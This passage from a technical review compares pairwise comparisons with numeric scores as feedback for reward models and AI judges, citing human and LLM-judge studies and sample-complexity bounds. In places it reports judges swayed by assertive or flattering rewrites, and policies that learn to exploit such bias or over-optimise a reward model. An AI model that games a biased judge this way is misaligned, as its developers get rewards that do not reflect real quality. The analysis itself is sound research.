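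The theorem concerns the winner in the data, which may not be the response that most people prefer. If a response has a 70% chance of beating each of nine rivals and each pair gets one verdict, it wins all nine only 4% of the time. Most preference datasets compare two responses per prompt, so they can't contain a cycle or a meaningful Condorcet winner for any one prompt. The reward model's ranking of other responses then depends on how the model generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

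A scalar model can handle even the 70% cycle if all pairs are sampled equally. It then gives A, B and C the same score, so the KL-regularised policy stays at the reference. If the reference treats the three responses equally, this policy is the Nash equilibrium. The scalar model failed only when some pairs were missing or over-represented, so a developer who suspects cycles can collect the missing comparisons before replacing the reward model.

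## Do people compare more reliably than they score?

If people could score answers reliably, developers would have little reason to collect comparisons and recover scores from them. Scores also carry more information than a comparison. A rater who gives one answer 4 out of 5 and another 3 shows which is better and by how much, and a developer who wants only the order can discard the rest. Under the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about the thing measured. By that reasoning, developers should always collect scores and convert them to comparisons if they need to.

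But the inequality applies only if people compare two answers by privately scoring each one and reporting which score is higher, which they may not do. A rater's standard for a 4 can drift over an afternoon, and different raters may use the scale differently, but neither problem affects a choice between two answers on the same screen.

### Seven tasks for crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks. They set seven tasks and recruited 100 people for each. Some workers, chosen at random, answered each question with a number, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and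 counted a tie as half an error. For the tasks on taglines and search results, which have no correct answers, "error" means the share of answers that disagreed with each other.

A follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), gives different figures for what appear to be the same experiments. In each cell of the table, the figure for comparing comes before the figure for scoring.

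| Task | Error, 2014 paper | Error, 2015 paper | Median time, 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
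| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparing does better than scoring on every task, with a gap of 29 points for distances. In the 2015 figures, the gap for distances is only 3 points, and scoring is slightly ahead on taglines. Some entries in the earlier table may have been in the wrong place, because 144 seconds appears there for comparing spelling but in the later table for scoring distances. Comparing has a large advantage for circles and piano notes in both papers. With about 50 people per version, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance.

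The two papers report conflicting results on whether comparing or scoring works better for judging taglines on originality, clarity and relevance, the task most like judging a language model's answers. Comparing has the clearest advantage in perceptual tasks, where people have little sense of the numerical scale but can tell which circle is bigger.

Workers who compared also finished 27% to 56% sooner, according to the 2015 figures. But these times are for a whole task, and ten photographs need ten scores but as few as five comparisons, so a single comparison may not be quicker than a single score.

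### When lower noise makes up for less information

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, however reliable it is, so a lower error rate alone doesn't show which format a developer should choose. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately the qualities of *d* items can be estimated from *n* judgements in each format. They model a score as the item's quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. For comparisons they use Thurstone's model, in which the rater perceives the difference in quality plus noise with standard deviation σ_o, and reports only which item seems better.

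Their yardstick is the minimax risk, the average squared error of the best possible estimation method on the qualities that are hardest for it. Scoring is the easy case. Each item gets *n*/*d* scores, and averaging them divides the variance by that number, so the risk per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

If raters compare every pair equally often and *n* is large enough, the risk per item for comparing lies between two bounds:

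$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\;\le\;\text{risk}\;\le\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n},\qquad \kappa=p(1-p).$$

Here all qualities lie between −*B* and *B*, and *p* is the chance that an item at the top of this range beats one at the bottom. Both formats' errors grow in proportion to *d* and shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. Collecting more judgements or adding more items therefore doesn't favour either format, and the choice depends on the two noise levels and the spread of quality.

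The spread in item quality matters because it changes κ. If all the items are about equally good, κ is close to 0.25. If *B* equals σ_o, the best possible item beats the worst 97.7% of the time and κ falls to 0.022. If *B* is twice σ_o, κ is about 0.00003 and the upper bound becomes extremely large. As with Bradley-Terry scores, when one item almost always wins, the results give little information about how much better it is. Scoring avoids this problem because, in this model, the noise in an item's score doesn't depend on the other items.

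The bounds are too loose to settle realistic cases. With *B* equal to σ_o, the theorem guarantees that comparing is better if scores are more than 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and that scoring is better if scores are less than 1/237 as noisy. Nearly all real tasks fall in between.

For many items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a sharper estimate of the risk of comparing, about (π/4)*d*σ_o²/*n*. If people compared by privately scoring both items and subtracting, σ_o² would be twice σ_c², and comparing would need about 57% more judgements to match scoring. Comparing has lower risk only if σ_o² is less than about 1.27 times σ_c², and this threshold falls as the gaps in quality widen. So comparisons have to be less noisy than private scoring would make them, but not by a factor of 100.

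The 2015 paper states the rule more simply. Comparing has the lower risk if b_u σ_o² is less than σ_c², and scoring has the lower risk if b_ℓ σ_o² is greater than σ_c², where b_u and b_ℓ depend only on σ_o and *B*. Shah and colleagues also prove that the error of comparisons grows with *d* and shrinks with *n* in the same way for a family of choice curves that includes Bradley-Terry. They leave the exact boundary between the two formats to future work. The 2014 paper recommends running a small trial on items with known answers to measure the noise in each format.

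That advice applies to language models better than the theorem does, because the theorem assumes that raters compare every pair of items repeatedly, which rarely happens in preference datasets.

Shah and colleagues also tested how the noise affected the final estimates. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group and used their answers to estimate all the quantities in a task. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately than scores on all three tasks. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.51 for comparisons and 0.30 for scores on piano notes, and 0.28 and 0.13 on spelling. Comparisons also gave better estimates of the quantities' sizes on piano notes, but the two formats were about equal on spelling, with squared errors of 0.358 and 0.350.

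In the third task, on distances, the scores' rank correlation was only 0.09, which means that about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. This fits the 2014 error rate and not the revised 20%. Both papers report the same correlation, so the distance task is weak evidence for either side.

### Students judging translations

Estimating distances is very different from judging prose. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports a closer test, using machine translations of German talks into English. Sixteen university students scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could choose no preference. Raters saw a quarter of the pairs twice, to measure whether they agreed with themselves. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is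 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Agreement | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with themselves | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Raters with each other | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Same, each rater's scores standardised | – | 0.28 |
| Same, only the most self-consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Same, without the most disputed translations | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when scoring, but with so few raters the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). They agreed with each other about equally in both formats. Scores can be standardised by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores, which removes differences in harshness. Comparisons have no similar differences to correct.

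The last two rows suggest that the two formats are unreliable for different reasons. Many of the scorers were inconsistent, so dropping the worst half helped a great deal. Those who compared were more consistent individually but disagreed with each other about pairs of similar translations, and dropping the disputed items helped more than it did for scores. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), students rated comparing 5.7 and scoring 4.8.

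*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), a later overview, cites 0.51 and 0.39 and calls the common belief that comparing is easier false for translation. The data don't support so strong a claim. The scoring figure comes from the best eight of sixteen raters and the comparing figure from the best five of fourteen, with a different cut-off for each group, and filtering by translation instead of by rater reverses the ranking of the two formats. A fairer reading is that neither format was clearly more reliable.

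### Experts who used both formats

In the studies so far, the people who scored were not the people who compared. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in all three formats. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. A formula turned the marked errors into scores. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha for whether one translation is better than, worse than or equal to another.

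| | Errors marked separately | Errors marked side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing between two translations raised agreement by only 0.02 and 0.01 compared with marking each one separately. The largest gain, for English to German, came when translators saw both translations and still marked every error. Much of the benefit of comparison may therefore come from seeing the other answer, and developers can show raters both answers while still collecting scores.

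The ties help explain why. If two translations contain the same mistake, a translator who reads them separately may mark it in one and miss it in the other, which creates a false difference. For Chinese to English, translators marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they read the translations separately and 68% of the time when they read them side by side. This comparison is imperfect because the separate marks date from 2023 and the rest from 2024. Song and colleagues also chose pairs of translation systems with similar quality, so the results apply mainly to such pairs. They estimate that choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors separately.

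The most direct evidence that people compare more reliably than they score comes from a study of art experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen specialists in Chinese painting to score 150 works from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, to compare them in pairs. Five experts judged each of three types of painting on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they compared works (Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 means identical rankings) than when they scored them (0.697).

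That gap overstates the advantage of comparing, because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but got only one score for each quality. When the scores were converted to comparisons and individual verdicts on the same pairs were examined, alpha was 0.37 for comparing and 0.31 for scoring. Comparing still came out more reliable, though a five-point scale produces many ties when converted, and the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them.

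Comparing produced the better rankings but took about 108 of the project's 115 hours. Rankings from three experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those from all five experts' scores. One expert's comparisons took about five times as long as those three experts' scores and matched the full panel's comparisons less closely, with a correlation of 0.86. If experts' time is limited, collecting scores from more experts could be a better use of it.

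Comparisons also did not fully determine the scale of the scores, as the Bradley-Terry model's free constant would suggest. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to turn the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The methods agreed almost perfectly on the order of the paintings, but their scores differed by 0.28 points on average. Anchoring a few paintings to scores the experts agreed on reduced the average difference to 0.16.

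The study also reports how often each judge's choices formed a cycle, which cannot be worked out from the combined votes on HelpSteer2. The rate ranged from 0.1% to 4.5% of triples, depending on the expert. For these judges at least, a single score per painting would have fitted most of the verdicts.

### Why agreement figures are hard to compare

Agreement depends heavily on which pairs the raters see. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two images had the better-matching caption, and two raters agreed 95% of the time on average. In many pairs, one caption matched its image much better than the other did, which made the choice easy. Choosing between two good answers from the same language model is much harder.

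Filtering matters just as much. When annotators compared the HelpSteer2 responses, their raw agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.84. Dropping pairs without a clear overall winner raised it to 0.88. The published kappa for the helpfulness ratings is 0.79. That is 0.09 lower, but filtering changed the kappa for comparisons by 0.39, so the gap is weak evidence that people compare more reliably than they score.

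A developer can also ask for both kinds of judgement, since a rater who has read two answers needs little extra time to score them. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes this practice for evaluation. Annotators score each answer from 1 to 5, then say which is better and whether it is slightly or much better. Counting slight and strong preferences equally didn't change the ranking of models, but the finer options made annotators more confident in their choices.

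### Reward models fitted to ratings and to comparisons

The most important test is whether a model can learn from the judgements. Kreutzer and colleagues fitted one reward model to their students' scores and a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons. They checked both against how much editing each translation would need to match a human reference. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on scores and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Reinforcement learning with the score-based model raised a translation system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, while the comparison-based model raised it to 27.8.

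Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from an automatic metric instead of people, and the model fitted to scores again had the higher correlation by a similar margin, 0.26 to 0.13, so unreliable raters don't explain the difference. The advantage more likely comes from extra information. Scoring gave two labels for every pair of translations and showed the size of the difference, while comparing gave only one label. Both correlations are low, and the models were small networks that learned mostly from 90,000 automatically scored translations.

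At a larger scale, Wang and colleagues found that the difference nearly vanished on RewardBench. However, their annotators saw both responses while rating them. Given Song and colleagues' results, those ratings may have had some of the reliability of comparisons, and ratings of responses seen alone might have done worse.

Training on both did better than training on either alone, but only when the loss accounted for how strongly annotators preferred one response. Wang and colleagues first fitted a model to the helpfulness ratings, then trained it further on the comparisons, giving more weight to strong preferences. This model scored 93.7% on RewardBench, against 93.0% for the ratings alone, and exaggerating the change made by the second stage raised the score to 94.1%. When the second stage ignored the strength of preferences, the score was 92.7%, slightly below that of the ratings model.

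Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one reward model on both comparisons and ratings. Its shared network outputs a Bradley-Terry score, learned from the comparisons, and predicted ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The two datasets don't have to contain the same responses. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy at two data sizes. The smaller is 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses, and the larger is 400,000 comparisons and 240,000 responses rated by GPT models. All four rows use the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

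| Output and data | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score, smaller set | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Predicted ratings, smaller set | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Bradley-Terry score, larger set | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| Predicted ratings, larger set | 50.6% | 63.6% |

Each output improved, but the jointly trained model also saw more data than either model trained alone, so the gain could come from the additional responses or from the mixture of formats. Converting the ratings to comparisons and adding them to the Bradley-Terry data would distinguish these explanations.

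The joint model was also harder to exploit. The researchers had a policy write up to 405 answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and evaluated the chosen answer with a larger reward model. With the 2-billion-parameter model trained only on comparisons, the chosen answers got worse as the number of candidates grew. With the joint model, they kept improving, even when its ratings output was not used to choose. Learning to predict ratings had evidently changed how the shared network evaluated answers.

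## Do AI judges compare more reliably than they score?

AI judges, like human ones, can either compare or score, and two recent experiments seem to give opposite answers about which is more reliable. In one, judges were 7 to 10 points more accurate when they compared than when they scored. In the other, changes of style reversed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of verdicts based on scores. The experiments measured different kinds of error, so both results can be right.

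### Judging simulated landings

Yu tested two of Google's models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, on flights from five stages of a policy's training on the spacecraft-landing task. Yu turned the flights into 2,046 text descriptions, each covering a flight from a given moment to its end. The descriptions included physical measurements, engine use and the outcome, but no rewards.

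The judges scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions two at a time in both orders, or ranked all the descriptions that started from the same moment. They could declare ties when comparing or ranking. Yu checked the results against the reward each lander went on to earn and counted a tie as half right.

| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
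| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The first two accuracy columns cover 6,792 pairs, and direct comparison covers 823. The stronger model was better at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so its scores tied half the pairs, while its rankings tied only 2.7%.

Ties explain most of the gap. If ties get half credit, the table implies that when the scores differed, the higher-scored flight was the better one about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. That is only slightly below the accuracy of the rankings on all pairs. The comparison isn't exact, because pairs with different scores are probably easier to judge than pairs with equal ones.

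Accuracy was modest in every format, partly because the reward included a condition that the judges' instructions didn't mention. Both judges were almost always right when only one lander had crashed. But they agreed with the reward only 62% to 66% of the time when one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing on its legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly.

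### Planting distractions

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features of an answer could mislead a judge. They had a language model rewrite answers to sound more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, without changing the content. The judges, Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, either scored each answer from 1 to 7 or compared two answers in both orders, with ties allowed.

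The 35% and 9% figures come from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with six older language models. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the rejected answer, and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

A flip may be reasonable, since MT-Bench questions are open-ended and some readers might prefer the new version. The flip rate for comparisons was almost the same for all three styles, between 34.9% and 35.5%, which suggests that some flips come from having a strong model rewrite the answer, whatever the style. Testing a neutral rewrite would show how many. But the scoring judges saw the same rewrites, so neither point explains why comparisons flipped about four times as often as scores.

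In a second test, the right answer was known because a program checked whether each response followed the prompt's three formatting instructions, such as the number of paragraphs. The judges had to assess only how well each response followed the instructions. When both responses followed all three, the judges gave them equal scores for 85% to 93% of pairs but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

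### Why the results differ

The two experiments treat ties in opposite ways. A judge that gave every answer a 9 would get 50% on Yu's test, no better than chance, but would never produce a flip on MT-Bench. Coarse scores therefore make a judge look bad when one answer really is better and good when the answers differ only in irrelevant ways.

But ties can't explain everything that Tripathi and colleagues found. In another version of the formatting test, one response followed all three instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. A judge was correct only if it ranked the first response higher, so a tie counted as wrong. Judges usually identified the better response, whether they were comparing or scoring. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, but scoring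 stayed about as accurate as before.

If the judges compared responses by scoring each one separately, they would have made the same choices in both formats. They must have given tone more weight when they saw the responses together, perhaps because a side-by-side view draws attention to every difference, relevant or not. Yu's descriptions were mostly lists of measurements, so the main differences between them were in how well the lander flew. In the formatting test, the most noticeable difference could be tone.

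A difference in how hard the pairs were doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree. In Yu's experiment, comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring on clearly different flights, but every format was close to chance on nearly equal ones. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, judges making comparisons were also easiest to mislead when the difference in quality was small. Comparing therefore helped little on close pairs in either experiment, and it made judgments worse when there was a distraction.

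AI judges often pick a winner even when two answers are close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. The models' average scores for the two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. They still chose winners, and 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for the same pair.

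### Position bias and judging in both orders

Many AI judges favour the answer in a particular position, regardless of its content. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this bias in 21 judges. The first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 points with Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and the strongest general models had less bias than small ones, but still had some.

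The direction of the bias varies too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 samples when the summaries were swapped. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in only one. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), Brocai and Becker found that the direction can reverse between tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini's two verdicts on a pair disagreed, it had favoured the first text 97% of the time for readability and 3% of the time for student essays. The average across tasks can therefore be near 50% even when the judge is strongly biased on each one.

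The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose the log-odds that a judge picks answer A are Δ + *b* when A comes first and Δ − *b* when it comes second. Here Δ is the judge's preference for A, and *b* is the pull of the first position. The average probability is

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\Delta+b)+\sigma(\Delta-b)\big],$$

which is above 50% exactly when Δ is positive, however large *b* is. If Δ is 0.5 and *b* is 1, the judge picks A 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. The average is 60%, close to the 62% that an unbiased judge would give. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, use this kind of average as a reward, as Pairwise-RL does.

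If the judge returns only a winner, developers often record a tie when swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. In the example, the more likely verdict favours A in one order and the other answer in the reverse order, so A's small lead disappears. Position bias then creates ties, much as a coarse scoring scale does.

These ties can be very common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 79% for GPT-4o-mini on one set of long texts.

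Most of the verdicts that change when the order is swapped concern close pairs. On the readability task, Brocai and Becker found that GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the most different quarter of pairs, but on only 66% of the most similar quarter. A judge can be inconsistent on many close pairs and still produce a good overall ranking. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but their rankings of 200 texts had similar correlations with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Inconsistency on close pairs matters more in training, because most training comparisons are between close pairs from the same policy.

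Judging each pair in both orders removes only the biases that depend on position. It doesn't remove a bias toward assertive answers, because an answer is equally assertive in either position. Tripathi and colleagues combined both orders, so position bias can't explain their results.

Scoring can also have a position bias, because a detailed rubric lists possible scores or criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests whether that order affects the result, and corrects for any such effect by rotating the list so that each score or criterion appears equally often in each position.

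### Other tests of the same judge in both formats

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chat responses, both by comparing the two responses and by scoring each one, and checked the results against an existing quality label for each response.

| | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when there was no tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
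| Accuracy with ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the 20-point gap comes from pairs with tied scores, as in Yu's experiment. GPT-5 often had a useful preference that its scores didn't show. When it gave two responses the same score but the reference had a winner, its comparisons almost always chose one, and 78.5% of those choices were right. Accuracy ranged from 66% for small differences in quality to 94% for large ones. The overall figures are higher because the sample included 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful.

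Comparing pairs lost its advantage when the task was to choose the best of four responses. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each method achieved. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, scoring achieved 26% and comparing all six pairs achieved 12%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 80% and 69%. The size of the gap is very uncertain because these tests are small and GPT-5's scores achieved only 21% on the main benchmark of 5,000 prompts. But the tests show that comparing every pair doesn't guarantee a better choice, even though it used about twice as many tokens.

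In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) also found that comparisons matched human judgements better than scores did. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge videos of robots and answers to questions about them. On 1,000 test cases, its comparisons had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, against 0.42 for its scores. An earlier model also did better when it compared (0.49 against 0.38), although its developers had trained it only to score. However, the human labels were preference ratings, which may suit a judge that compares. In the training data, the scores put the loser of the direct comparison ahead in about 20% of pairs.

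A finer scale can reduce ties, but only if the judge uses it. Landesberg let GPT-5 choose any score from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead averaged the possible scores on a fine scale, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. With Llama 3.1 70B, this reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Breaking ties doesn't necessarily help, though. When Landesberg adjusted several judges' scores using response length, fewer scores tied, but their agreement with the reference about which response was better fell by 3.7 points on average.

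Evidence on whether reasoning or detailed rubrics change the result is more limited and mixed. Landesberg found that asking the judge to think step by step before scoring reduced accuracy from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o use three rubrics to score written insights about charts. Scores from the strictest rubric, which made the judge match each claim to evidence in the chart, agreed best with human rankings, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.65 on two datasets. Correlations for the other rubrics ranged from 0.40 to 0.55. The researchers changed the criteria and the reasoning steps together, used only a few reports, and didn't test comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether scoring or comparison benefits more from a good rubric.

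### What a policy learns from a biased judge

A judge's accuracy doesn't distinguish random mistakes from consistent ones. Random mistakes don't favour any particular kind of answer on average, but a consistent bias towards assertive answers rewards the policy for assertiveness on every prompt during training.

Suppose a judge picks the more assertive of two equally good answers 60% of the time. As with Yu's gamble, win-rate training can then favour assertive answers until the policy writes no plain ones. If the judge prefers even stronger assertions, training can then make the answers more assertive again. The policy can't exploit position bias this way when the order is random, because it doesn't control where its answer appears.

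Scoring reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. In the formatting test, 7% to 15% of equally good pairs still got different scores. If those differences usually favour the assertive response, the policy can learn to be assertive. GRPO can also magnify the differences, as it does other small score gaps. Scoring has its own biases too. Gan and colleagues found that longer insights got higher scores, although the longer ones may have been better.

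Without training a policy, Tripathi and colleagues showed how easily a judge's bias can raise a model's ranking. They rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench to sound more assertive. Those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores.

Yu used an AI judge to train a lander policy to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement that the usual reward doesn't include. Before training, the judge, Flash-Lite, chose the left landing over the right one in 98% of pairs. But in all five training runs, every flight crashed. Early in training, nearly all the comparisons were between two crashes, and the descriptions left out speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a violent impact.

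Yu added those details and trained again. Of the flights that didn't crash, 99% ended on the left, so the policy had learned the new requirement. But only 27% of flights landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. Another 43% ran out of time, some of them possibly because the judge had only a weak preference between a lander at rest and one standing with its engines on. The judge was still near chance, at 53%, when comparing crashes of similar severity. Testing a judge only on the distinction that matters at the end of training can therefore miss problems with the comparisons the policy depends on at the start.

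## How many comparisons does each route need?

Sample-complexity bounds relate the number of comparisons, *n*, to the error of the reward model or policy trained on them. A typical bound guarantees that, except with a small probability δ, the error is at most a constant times √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of unknown weights. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons, whereas halving a bound proportional to *d*/*n* takes only twice as many.

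Most proofs don't give useful values for the constants, so bounds are better at showing how the number of comparisons needed grows than how large it is. A method's error may also be lower than its upper bound, so proving that DPO needs more comparisons than a reward model requires a lower bound on DPO's error that is above an upper bound on the reward model's error for the same number of comparisons.

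The usual assumptions are that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the compared pairs cover the responses that matter. Bounds for general preferences, such as those for Nash learning, require more comparisons because they are derived without assuming that each response has a single score.

### Learning a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound for reward models in which only the last layer is trained. That layer computes a weighted sum of *d* features of the prompt and response, using learned weights. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Mistral models. In practice developers train the whole network, so fixed features are a simplification.

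With good coverage, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i\big)^2}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}.$$

Here Δ_i is the true score difference in the *i*-th comparison and the hat marks the estimate, so the left-hand side is the typical error in a score difference. *R* is the largest absolute value a reward can have, and *C* is an unspecified constant. With *d* = 4,096 features and *n* = 40,000 comparisons, √(*d*/*n*) is 0.32. If *R* is 1, dividing by γ raises this to 1.6. Two rewards can then differ by at most 2, so even with *C* equal to 1, the bound would guarantee almost nothing at this size.

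The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the reward range. Raising *R* from 1 to 5 lowers γ from 0.20 to 0.0066, which multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 870. A standard large-sample calculation uses γ instead of γ², which reduces the factor to about 30, but the growth is still exponential.

As in Shah and colleagues' bounds, the exponential factor appears because near-certain comparisons give little information about the size of a gap. Suppose one response beats another 99.9% of the time, a gap of 6.9 points. It has a 98% chance of winning all of 20 comparisons. Twenty straight wins show which response is better, but at the 95% confidence level they are compatible with any gap above about 1.8 points. The table shows how many comparisons of a single pair it takes to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.25 points.

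| Better response wins | True gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 64 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 81 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 350 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1,600 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 16,000 |

Evenly matched pairs aren't always the most informative, however. A reward model learns weights that apply to many pairs, and comparing two responses with identical features provides no information about those weights. Liu, Shi and Sun's formula for the information in a comparison multiplies *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the chance that one response wins, by the square of the difference in features. If the reward depends on one feature with a weight of 1, the most informative pair differs by 2.4 points, and the better response wins 92% of the time. A pair that differs by 1 point provides less than half as much information about the weight, and a pair that differs by 6 points provides a fifth as much.

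Zhu and colleagues also study rankings of several responses, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. They assume a judge picks the best response by a Bradley-Terry-like rule, then the best of the rest, and so on. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did, still leads to the right weights with enough data. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples, because the pairs from one ranking aren't independent.

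### Coverage

A reward model can estimate score differences accurately on the compared pairs and still lead to a poor policy, because the policy may produce responses with features that rarely differed within those pairs. If a feature differs in only 1% of pairs, the error in its weight is about ten times as large as if it differed in all of them. Zhu and colleagues' bound for policies therefore multiplies the reward model's error by a coverage factor, which is large when the best policy's responses have features that rarely differed in the comparisons.

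Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because a response with few comparisons can get too high a score by luck. A cautious method like Ye and colleagues', which chooses the policy with the best worst case, avoids this problem. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on √(*d*/*n*) by more than a constant factor, where *d* is the number of features in the reward model.

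Developers can't run this cautious method exactly on a large network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Developers who can still collect data can also ask judges about pairs whose feature differences are rare in the existing comparisons.

### Bounds for the reward-model route and DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive bounds for both routes in one setting. The reward is a weighted sum of *d_R* features and lies between 0 and 1. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of *d_P* features. The error is the average true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, with no KL penalty subtracted. If the developer can solve each optimisation problem exactly, the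 errors are of order

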